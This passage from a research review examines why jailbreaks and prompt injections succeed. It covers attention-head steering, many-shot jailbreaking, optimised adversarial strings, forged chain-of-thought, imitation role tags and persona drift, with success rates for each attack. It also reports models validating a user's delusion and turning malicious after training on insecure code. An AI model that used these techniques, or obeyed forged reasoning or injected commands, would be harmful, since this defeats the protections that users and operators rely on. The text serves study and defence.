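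Δ = D(P_clean ‖ P_jailbreak) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

where each P is a run's distribution over the next token. This formula does not fit the procedure as described. Deng and colleagues write that they copied activity from the jailbreak run into the clean run, but in that case a head that does nothing leaves the patched output equal to the clean one and gets the highest possible score. The formula works if the copying goes from the clean run into the jailbreak run. Their remark that a high-scoring head restores clean behaviour also fits that direction, so the mistake is probably in the description.

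Averaged over 100 requests to Llama, most heads scored close to zero. The high scores were concentrated in a few heads, especially in layers 15–17 and 25–27. The researchers then ablated each of the ten highest-scoring heads, meaning they set its output to zero. They called a head a safety head if attacks succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often.

They also tested the heads by scaling, which multiplies a head's output by a constant. The table gives attack success rates for Llama, in percent, when they multiplied the output of three heads by five or switched three heads off.

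| Test set | Unchanged | Safety heads × 5 | Continuation heads × 5 | Safety heads off | Continuation heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 | 34.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

Three heads out of more than a thousand can evidently change the result a lot, while switching off random heads had almost no effect. Amplifying the continuation heads raised attack success on AdvBench by 48 percentage points, but removing them lowered it by only 5, so most of the attacks that worked on the unchanged model would have worked without these heads. Multiplying their output by five also takes the network well outside its normal range, and random heads were not amplified on their own for comparison.

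The safety heads seemed to have different functions in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether a request was harmful, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Switching off Llama's safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads apparently help it recognise harm. Switching off Qwen's left its share unchanged at 97.1%, but amplifying them fivefold reduced it to 44.6%. The researchers conclude that Qwen's heads drive refusal itself and that, when amplified, they made the model answer "no" even where "yes" was correct. Such strong amplification might also have damaged Qwen's judgement in some other way.

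### Steering between the two kinds of head

If the two groups of heads compete, strengthening one against the other should make a model safer. Deng and colleagues' steering method runs the model three times for every token: once unchanged, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified. It then combines the resulting logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

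z = z_base + α × (z_safety − z_continuation)

A token becomes more likely if the safety heads favour it and less likely if the continuation heads do. Three runs are slow, so the researchers also trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered replies in a single run. The next table shows, in percentages, attack success on two test sets and the score on IFEval, a benchmark of ordinary instruction-following.

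| Model and method | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 26.0 | 58.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama, steered | 11.0 | 10.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama, steered with random heads | 24.0 | 53.0 | 28.8 |
| Llama, trained to imitate steering | 9.0 | 12.0 | 31.4 |
| Llama, ordinary safety fine-tuning | 8.0 | 10.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen, unchanged | 36.0 | 68.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen, steered | 9.0 | 7.0 | 61.6 |
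| Qwen, steered with random heads | 30.0 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen, trained to imitate steering | 8.0 | 5.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen, ordinary safety fine-tuning | 18.0 | 11.0 | 59.2 |

The random heads are an important control, because adding and subtracting altered copies of a model's output might change its replies whichever heads were used. Attack success fell by only 1 to 6 points with random heads and by 15 to 61 points with the selected heads, so the choice of heads mattered. Deng and colleagues chose the steering strength α using results on the same two test sets, so the exact figures are somewhat inflated, but the other strengths they tried also reduced attack success substantially.

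It is less clear that the competition is between continuation and safety. Deng and colleagues defined a continuation head by its effect on attack success and never tested whether it helps the model continue ordinary text, so the name remains a hypothesis. These heads might instead help the model follow the user's instructions, keep to a format or agree with earlier text, any of which would help an attack. If they do support continuation in general, they should exist in the base model, and switching them off should make that model worse at predicting novels and news reports.

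The replies were also limited to 32 tokens, so they show how a reply starts but not how it ends. One of Qwen's replies without steering condemned a request for help with breaking into a network but then called the information educational, so help might have followed. Both models have only 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The findings concern a single cue, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they may not extend to larger models or to role play, long conversations and meaningless strings.

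### Hundreds of examples

A forged opening puts a few compliant words in the assistant's turn. An attacker can also invent whole exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and place the real question after them. When models could read only a few pages at a time, only a handful of these exchanges would fit. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues used much longer inputs in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. Against Claude 2.0, five invented exchanges had no effect, but 256 worked consistently.

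They found that the effect followed a power law. On average over many requests,

−log P(harmful reply | n examples) ≈ C × n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of examples, C measures how unlikely the reply is at the start, α how quickly the examples take effect, and K is a floor that more examples can't lower. As an illustration, take C = 6, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The harmful reply then has a probability of 0.2% after one example, 5% after four, 22% after sixteen, 47% after 64 and 69% after 256.

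Harmless tasks followed laws of the same form, which suggests that the attack uses the model's general ability to pick up a pattern from its input. Standard safety training mainly raised C and left α much the same. In the illustration, doubling C would increase the number of examples the attacker needs to reach 47% from 64 to 256. Such training makes the attack longer but doesn't prevent it, as Wolf and colleagues' theorem would predict.

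Later work has confirmed the general pattern but put the exact formula in doubt. The formulas that Arora and colleagues compared fitted about equally well, and Bigelow and colleagues used one that gives an S-shaped rise in probability instead of a power law. A few hundred replies by a reckless assistant are evidence about both the assistant's character and how the document continues, and none of these curves separates the two.

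Whole forged turns remain a concern in current models. The Mythos 5 system card distinguishes them from partly written replies, and the restriction on prefilling applies only to partly written replies. Anthropic had other models run about 2,900 test sessions with each Claude model, and the testing models could insert harmful turns written as if by the Claude model. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to these turns as the older Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports an overall score but not how attack success changes with the number of forged turns, so the results don't show whether a power law still holds.

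### Strings without meaning

Some jailbreaks contain nothing that a person would recognise as persuasion. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues added a string of tokens to a harmful request and had a program search for the string that minimised

−log P(compliant opening | request, string)

The search starts from an arbitrary string. At each step, the program uses the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output, to choose promising replacements for individual tokens. It tries a number of these, keeps the best and repeats. The results often look like jumbled fragments of code and prose.

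The program optimises only the opening of the reply, and the model usually has to continue to the harmful answer by itself. Qi and colleagues think this is why the attack is practical, because a short opening is an easy target and shallow safety training does little once the model has produced it. Their figures fit this explanation. On the same 330 requests, optimised strings succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat 36.5% of the time, slightly less often than a forged opening of five tokens. The strings seem to give the attacker roughly what writing the opening directly would, but a little less reliably.

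The repair reduced the strings' success rate to 18.4% on these requests, and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. Some of the remaining successes may come from strings that affect more than the opening. One could check this by deleting the string once the model has written its compliant opening, then letting the model continue. If it complied as often as it does with the string left in place, the string would be affecting only the opening.

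Marks and colleagues think the strings exploit faults in the network without changing the assistant's character. They compare the language model to an author and the assistant to a character. An attacker who gets the author drunk can make the character behave uncharacteristically, even though the author's idea of the character hasn't changed.

This argument assumes that a string meaningless to people is also meaningless to the model. But the optimisation could have found an input that the network represents much like a description of an eager, compliant assistant. Networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the representations of concepts partly overlap. An overlap causes little trouble in training if the two concepts never occur together, but an attacker could later exploit it with an odd combination of tokens. The cause would still be a fault in the network, but the fault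 would work by changing the character. Marks and colleagues' analogy does not rule this out, since a drunk author might also change their mind about the character.

Strings optimised on one model sometimes work on another, which is some evidence against the idea that they exploit accidental faults in a single network. But models trained on similar text might share many of their faults, just as they might share a representation of a compliant assistant. To help distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could keep the string in place and ask about something unrelated, such as the assistant's values. If the string changed those answers, that would suggest it had changed the character the model was playing. If the answers stayed the same, the string would more probably have affected only how the reply began.

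## How models represent who is speaking

When an assistant obeys a command in an email, its reply seldom shows whether it mistook the command for the user's or identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues investigate this question by examining the activity that a text produces inside the model before it starts to reply.

Every layer of a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, the token's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. For each role, it multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results, then converts the totals into probabilities:

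P(role | h) = exp(w_role · h + b_role) / Σᵣ exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ)

Here h is the list of activations, w_role is the list of weights for one role, b_role is a constant, and the sum runs over all the roles. Researchers fit the weights on tokens whose role they know and leave the model unchanged. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the role in an easily readable form, but the model does not necessarily use it.

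Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text and made five copies of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output. They trained the probe to identify each copy's tag from the activations of the words between the tags. The words were identical and filler text kept their positions comparable, so the probe could rely only on the effect of the tags. With ordinary chats, it could have learned differences in style instead, because users often ask questions while gpt-oss reasons in clipped notes that tend to begin "The user wants". The probability the probe assigns to a token being user text is the token's "Userness", and the probability it assigns to the token being reasoning is its "CoTness", from "chain of thought", a common name for a model's written reasoning.

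### Style against tags

Ye and colleagues began with a single conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and the smaller gpt-oss model. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages and the model's answers averaged 5% or less. When the researchers deleted every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags. The reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness when they put the whole conversation inside user tags.

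In this conversation, writing that sounded like reasoning affected the activations much as a reasoning tag would, and it outweighed a tag that contradicted it. To test whether this holds more widely, the researchers measured user messages from 200 real conversations in four open models. They compared each conversation with its correct user tags to a version with the entire conversation inside tool tags, as if it came from a web page. The table gives average scores for the user's words, in percent.

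| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | "Toolness" in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

If tags determined how the models represent a speaker, Userness in tool tags would be close to zero. The tags did have some effect, and its size differed between models. For gpt-oss-20b, the change of tag cut the odds that a word was the user's from about 330:1 to 7:1, a factor of 47. For Qwen3, the odds fell only from 5.1:1 to 3.1:1. (These figures are rough, because the percentages are averages over many tokens.)

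The measurements by Ye and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the activations. Their probe computes one weighted sum of activations per role, with weights fitted on text that has no particular conversational style. A different combination of activations, which style hardly affects, might still record the true tag. Researchers could look for it by training a probe on text with deliberately mismatched styles and tags.

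All four models are also open, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues add that every model they tested clearly separates user from assistant text, but fewer separate out reasoning. Their most detailed results come from gpt-oss-20b, which is especially good at separating out reasoning and so suits the method unusually well.

### Forged reasoning

If a model recognises its own reasoning by style, an attacker should be able to write text that the model accepts as its own conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. They used a second language model to write a passage that imitated the target's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. They added this passage to a harmful request in the user's message, or to a command hidden in a web page. If the attack failed, they did not revise the passage and try again.

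They tried the attack on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average. Its success rate was above 80% for o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and 17–52% for three versions of GPT-5. On three models from other developers, it succeeded 74–92% of the time. In the web page test, where ordinary injections had mostly failed, it succeeded 56–70% of the time.

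The quality of the argument made almost no difference. Some forgeries gave a plausible reason for complying, while others relied on the user having a lucky coin or wearing a green shirt. On average, the plausible forgeries succeeded 63% of the time and the absurd ones 60%. If the models had weighed the argument as an outside claim, the absurd versions should have done much worse. The result makes more sense if the models were acting on a conclusion they treated as already reached.

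Style made a large difference. When a language model reworded the forgeries in more normal prose, with instructions to keep the content the same, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues also changed one feature at a time:

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 61 |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75 | 58 |
| "The user" replaced | 65 | 42 |
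| Five most typical word pairs replaced | 60 | 42 |
| Clipped syntax rewritten | 42 | 26 |
| Full rewording | 20 | 10 |

Fully rewording the text in normal prose may change more than style. For example, it might make an invented policy sound less official or state the permission less firmly. The partial changes reduce this worry, because replacing "The user" with a phrase such as "The request" barely changes the argument but still lowered success by 19 percentage points.

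According to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning by June 2026. The models still seem to rely on style, discounting reasoning that does not sound like their own. Charles Ye, who comments online as charlescye, suspects that training models to do this also makes them rely less on their real reasoning, which would make their written reasoning a poorer guide to what they do next.

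### Does the confusion cause the compliance?

Ye and colleagues combined the 313 forgeries with their reworded versions and sorted all 626 attempts into groups by CoTness. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. But this rise could mostly reflect the difference between the original and reworded texts.

Their experiment with agents avoids this problem by putting the same command, to upload a file of secrets, in 212 different wrappers. Some wrappers stated that the user had written what followed, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some were arbitrary text. The researchers measured the Userness of only the command, not the wrapper. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

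Wrappers that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Userness also predicted success among wrappers that declared the same role. In a logistic regression controlling for declared role, its coefficient was 6.01, so a ten-percentage-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601).

Owain Mogford, a professional AI red-teamer, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. Mogford then used 16 harmful requests to test the effect of changing the model's CoTness without changing the text. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction hardly affected attack success. However, this method was too weak to test anything, because pushing them along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had little effect.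 Replacing the activations of a forged passage with those of its reworded version cut success from 75% to 25%, but so did a random change of the same size.

Mogford suggests that the probe's reading may predict which attacks succeed without being the cause of their success. Two further observations made Mogford lean towards this view without settling on it. About 95% of the difference in activations between forged and reworded passages lay outside the directions that the probe reads, and CoTness no longer predicted success among passages in the same style.

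Ye agreed that the probe measures a consequence of the model's internal sense of role and does not locate its cause. Ye's team also tried steering, but the early successes were not robust. To argue for causation, Ye relies on the wrappers and uses the method of instrumental variables from economics. If a wrapper affects success only by changing the perceived role, any change in success it produces must come from the change in role.

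That condition is hard to verify. A wrapper that imitates the end of a tool's output and the start of a user's message also makes compliance a more natural continuation of the transcript, which could make the attack succeed more often even if the model never attributed the command to the user. Ye responds that any hidden factor that fits the data would have to be the role itself or a component of it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a role.

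### Position and the system prompt

The probe can also measure how strongly a model represents text as part of the system prompt. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. The first untagged words scored close to 100% as system text, and scores fell almost steadily as the text went on. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged words just before it. Even when the system prompt was placed first, its score dropped quickly from one token to the next, which may help explain why long system prompts lose influence.

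This would explain the shortcut that Wang, Jiang and colleagues found in fine-tuned models, which identified instructions partly by how close they were to the beginning. But Ye and colleagues ran the position test only on gpt-oss-20b. That model always receives a system message at the start, so it has presumably had little training on system tags that come later.

They also used the probe to predict which instruction a model would follow when the system prompt and the user conflicted, using 160 prompts from *Control Illusion*. The ratio of system to user scores predicted this with an AUC of 0.74, compared with only 0.59 for prompt length. The AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random case of one outcome above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

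Models do not always follow the earlier of two conflicting instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied how 14 open models received them. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first 72–95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first 23–63% of the time. In most conflicts between a policy at the start of the system message and a later message, every Qwen model followed the later message, but gpt-oss followed the policy when it took an action. The position effect that Ye and colleagues measured may therefore be stronger in gpt-oss than in other models.

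Laddha and colleagues also put the same policy at the start of a user message, with a label naming the operator as its source. In tasks that involved tools and files, every model followed the policy more often in this form than in the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The label was ordinary text that an attacker could also write.

### Steering towards the system prompt

Strengthening a model's internal sense of authority should help if a weak one is the problem. Zeng tried this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Who is In Charge?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, using an enlarged set of the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. Probes of the model's early layers could predict whether it would follow the higher authority, the lower one or neither. The probe weights for system-user conflicts had almost nothing in common with those for conflicts between social authorities.

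Zeng also calculated how much each instruction's tokens raised or lowered the score of the reply's first word. The system's and the user's instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of prompts, though the figure in Zeng's conference abstract is 17%. When they did, the system's instruction prevailed only 10.9% of the time. When instructions from a majority and a minority of professionals pushed in opposite directions, the majority's prevailed 71.7% of the time.

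Because the model deferred to majorities, Zeng tried to steer it to treat the system prompt the same way. The steering vector was the average activation in majority conflicts minus the average in system-user conflicts. Zeng then asked the model for the capital of China, with an instruction in one role to use fewer than five words and an instruction in the other to use more than thirty. Stronger steering shortened the reply whether the instruction to be brief came from the system or the user. Zeng concludes that steering increased compliance in general but did not restore the system's authority.

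Even that conclusion rests on weak evidence. A vector that only made replies shorter would have given the same results, and random vectors of the same size sometimes shortened replies too.

In a follow-up, *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different vector. They trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts, such as bulleted against numbered lists, and steered Llama 3.1 8B along the average of the probes' directions. This raised the share of coherent replies that followed only the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 15.6%, so a direction that works well as a probe does not necessarily work well for steering.

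Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested each of four conflicts in both arrangements, swapping which role gave which instruction. In two of the four, steering worked well in one arrangement and hardly at all in the other. One would expect this if the vector partly pushed the model towards a particular format or verb tense, regardless of which role had asked for it.

*Readable Before Actionable* used probes to distinguish commands that the user wanted carried out from the same commands given as text to summarise. The probes reached an AUC of about 0.92, even when quotation marks were misleading. The researchers then paired a request for the weather with one for a calculation, and copied activations from one run of Qwen2.5 7B into the other only along the direction that separated commands from data. In later layers, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases, compared with 4–7% when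 they copied everything except that direction.

Both paired requests were genuine user instructions, so a direction that represented only role should have had similar values for both. The direction must also have carried information about which tool the model was about to choose. The same edit never changed that choice in earlier layers, where the role was already readable.

### Newer models and imitation tags

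In 2026, Dave Fisher, an independent researcher, followed up the work of Ye and colleagues with about 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. In one test, a user asked about the weather, and the tool's result contained a command to ignore the question and reply with a code phrase. Claude Opus 5 ignored the command in all six trials, but obeyed it in all six when the same text arrived as a user's message. If the source made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 460 tests.

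The hierarchy requires models to obey users, so Opus 5 made no mistakes here, and it must have relied on the real role tags. That is hard to reconcile with a general claim that style outweighs tags. However, the command succeeded in 33% of trials when Fisher surrounded it with imitation tags that appeared to end the tool's output and begin a user's message, and in 83% when the imitation tags copied Llama 3's format. The same wording without the imitation tags never succeeded. The samples were very small, and the code phrase made it obvious that this was a test.

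A larger study, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing injections against agents, to compare how often models carried out malicious tasks when the user requested them and when a tool's output imitated a user's message. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 complied with forged messages about as often as with real ones. The rates for real and forged messages were 28.6% and 29.7% for Opus 5, and 49.8% and 47.8% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.8 was more resistant to forged messages, with rates of 34.8% and 22.0%. The attacker could insert any characters into the tool's output, some of which a real tool might filter out.

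The software turned these imitation tags into ordinary tokens, so a model could in principle have distinguished them from real tags. Edelman and colleagues point out that even a two-layer network could do this reliably by looking up the role name that follows the most recent special token. But in ordinary training data, a model can identify roles almost perfectly from style alone or from anything that resembles a tag, so it doesn't have to learn the reliable method.

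To find out which cues models had learned, the researchers asked them whether a passage came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when only the content was misleading, but it was often wrong when imitation tags surrounded neutral text. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content than with imitation tags. The dominance of style that Ye and colleagues measured in four models is therefore one of several patterns.

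Training a model to resist one kind of injection can replace that weakness with another. Edelman and colleagues built a tiny model that at first used content to identify roles. After training against injections with misleading content, it relied on tags instead, but did not distinguish real tags from imitations. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B against imitation tags, it became no better at resisting misleading content. Training it against misleading content gave only slight protection against some imitation tags, and none against copies of Qwen's own format.

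Edelman and colleagues also give some of the best evidence that misattribution accompanies successful attacks. When asked who had sent each part of a tool's output, models named the wrong source if and only if that part was a successful injection. But these answers are easy to manipulate. When the injection also told the model to attribute everything to the tool, Gemma 4 31B almost always did so.

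Edelman and colleagues trained probes on whole conversations made of random tokens, and these probes separated clean tool outputs from successful injections almost perfectly. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted Ye and colleagues' original probes to a Qwen and a Gemma model and reported AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.82. How well a probe measures role confusion evidently depends a lot on how researchers build it.

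### Role confusion and the continuation account

Role confusion mostly supports the continuation account and fills in a step that it leaves vague, which is how the model infers who wrote a passage. In the mixture formula, the tag, the style and any written label are all evidence for or against the hypothesis that the user wrote it. Once that hypothesis has most of the weight, the model continues the text accordingly, because a user's command is usually followed by an attempt to carry it out. Likewise, reasoning that concludes in favour of an answer is usually followed by that answer. Ye suspects that models acquire much of their role behaviour in pre-training, before developers teach them the tags, which would bring the two accounts even closer.

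The reworded forgeries rule out a simple version of the continuation account, in which only the content of the preceding text matters. They contained the same conclusion as the originals, so under that version they should have made compliance about as likely. The continuation account can explain why they failed only if models use style as evidence of who reached the conclusion, and that explanation includes role confusion.

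Attacks can succeed without role confusion, so role confusion cannot replace the continuation account. In Fisher's tests, the largest Qwen3.5 model labeled the injected text as an injection in its reasoning in 62 of 86 trials, but still obeyed it in 39 of those 62. The model had often guessed that it was meant to comply as part of the test, so these 39 trials are not clean examples of knowing disobedience.

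A more informative comparison from Fisher used two equally calm requests in a tool's output. The request to include the code phrase somewhere in the answer succeeded 88.5% of the time, while the request to reply with only the phrase succeeded 34.4% of the time. This change seems unlikely to alter who appeared to be speaking, but an answer that includes an odd phrase is a more natural reply to a question about the weather than the phrase alone.

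Many jailbreaks, such as a forbidden request typed in Base64, don't imitate another speaker, so the model can attribute every word to the right source and still answer.

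## Evidence that jailbreaks change the model's persona

When a user asks a chatbot to play a ruthless criminal, the request comes openly from the user, and the model may give a harmful answer simply because the criminal would. The persona account extends this explanation to jailbreaks that never mention a character. The account comes from a theory of base models in which predicting a text means simulating the people in it.

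### Simulators and their characters

Early writers on AI safety divided future systems into agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounted in 2023. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that models like GPT-3 are instead simulators, and that the characters in their text are simulacra. janus compared the models to the laws of physics, which govern animals and rocks alike but have no goals. A good predictor can simulate characters with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. A chatbot that makes threats may therefore only be portraying someone who makes them.

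Cleo Nardo, in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), applied this idea to jailbreaks, in effect using the mixture formula with characters as the hypotheses. Nardo argued that training a chatbot to be well behaved also makes its opposite easier to reach, because stories often introduce a rule so that it can be broken, and an obedient character may be a rebel in disguise. (The name comes from the video-game character Luigi and his wicked counterpart, Waluigi.) On this view, an attacker treats the chatbot as people in fiction treat a rebel, until the rebel has nearly all the weight, rather than tricking the polite character.

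Nardo also conjectured that long conversations always end this way, because a disguised rebel can act polite but a polite character never rebels, so a single rebellious line permanently rules out the polite character. A commenter replied with a counterexample in which the polite character always writes A, the rebel writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the polite character, and the chance that a B ever appears is only 50%. Nardo accepted the mathematics. Another commenter pointed out that a model whose context holds only the last ten outputs would never assign the rebel a probability below 1 in 1,025, so a rebellion would happen eventually. Nardo still dropped the claim that rebellion is inevitable, because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

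Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, gave the theory a more cautious form. They compared a chatbot to an improvising actor whose part develops during the show. In a game of twenty questions, a model does not commit to an object at the start. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it will sometimes reveal a different object that fits just as well. The model does not commit to a fixed character either, so the conversation can extend or overwrite the developer's description of the assistant. Shanahan and colleagues added that a jailbreak does not expose the model's true self, because a base model has no authentic voice underneath its characters. They confined their argument to base models, though, and post-training might produce something more fixed.

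nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that developers left the assistant's character badly underspecified, and that models filled the gaps partly with what people write about chatbots. One commenter doubted that such writing matters much. The commenter thought it might shift the odds between a good and a bad assistant by a couple of bits, a factor of about four, but that post-training shifts them far more.

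### How much does the persona explain?

These essays rely mostly on examples and analogies. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues draw testable predictions from the same idea. To predict how a training example will change a model, they ask what sort of character would give the reply it contains. Other researchers had found that models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to say they wanted to harm humans. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways, so the training makes a malicious character more likely. If the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code fits a cooperative assistant, and the broader change does not occur.

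Measurements inside models support this explanation. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the broader misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Another study that Marks and colleagues cite found directions in the activations for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt could all shift a model along these directions. This supports the persona account's link between training and jailbreaks, because it shows that a prompt alone can change a trait the model represents.

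Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off. In between, a simple routing mechanism chooses which character the network plays. A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020, in which case the system deceives the user although no character is lying.

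Even the operating-system view allows for additions that are not part of any character, such as a filter that blocks sexual content. An attack that got past such a filter would be a jailbreak without a change of persona. There is some evidence for such additions. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of internal features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often concern refusal or the tokens of the chat template, and they are the ones that matter most for jailbreaks and the instruction hierarchy.

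### Finding the Assistant inside a model

Shanahan and colleagues left open whether models represent their characters internally. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such representations in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and under each prompt the model answered 240 questions chosen to reveal character, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged how fully each of the 1,200 replies for each role stayed in character. The researchers discarded the replies that did not play the role and averaged the model's activations over the rest.

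They then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary assistant lay almost at the professional extreme of this direction, and much nearer the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

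v = (average activation as the ordinary assistant) − (average activation across fully played roles)

A reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its activations h with v, written ⟨h, v⟩. A high value means the model is close to its usual character.

To test whether post-training had created the axis, the researchers took it from chat models and added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. The axis evidently had some meaning before post-training, although its associations with being an AI apparently came later. The main directions of variation between roles were also nearly identical in Gemma's base and chat models. This is weaker evidence, because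 the base model was given replies that the chat model had written.

### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues next had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the model's nature. The drift could be harmful even though nobody was attempting a jailbreak. In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was developing a mind, and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." It had by then moved far from its usual position on the axis.

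The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. The models were therefore mostly responding to the current message rather than drifting steadily away from the Assistant, though a user's messages also depend on what came before.

One test counts against Nardo's idea that a model cannot return from a rebellious character. A user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and its position on the axis dropped while it gave unethical advice. Requests for ordinary explanations then brought it back into the Assistant's range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

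Distance from the Assistant persona also predicts harm, but only moderately. Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role and asked an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The model's position in the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the second, with a magnitude of 0.39–0.52. Replies from the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. Further away, harm also depended on the character. Demons gave more harmful answers than angels, though both lay about equally far from the Assistant. A jailbreak therefore has to do more than move the model away from the Assistant, and measuring distance alone will miss part of what changes.

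### Holding the persona in place

Assigning a model a persona can greatly increase its compliance with harmful requests. In a small 2026 test, simple persona prompts raised the average harm score of two recent Mistral models from under 0.05 to nearly 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lu and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers to 65–89% of these, compared with 0.5–4.5% when the question came without the persona.

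Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but more often the model still answered, in a harmless way. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and the user asked how to disrupt businesses, it normally suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, but with the push it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Pushing the activations the other way made the jailbreaks slightly more successful.

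A constant push also affects replies that need no correction, so Lu and colleagues developed a more selective method, which they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed on the axis. If τ is 5 and a token's position is 2, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The best results came from capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network, with τ close to the Assistant's average position.

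With these settings, harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%. The researchers checked for side effects with four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping did not reduce overall performance on these, and some settings raised a few scores slightly. In the broker conversation, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

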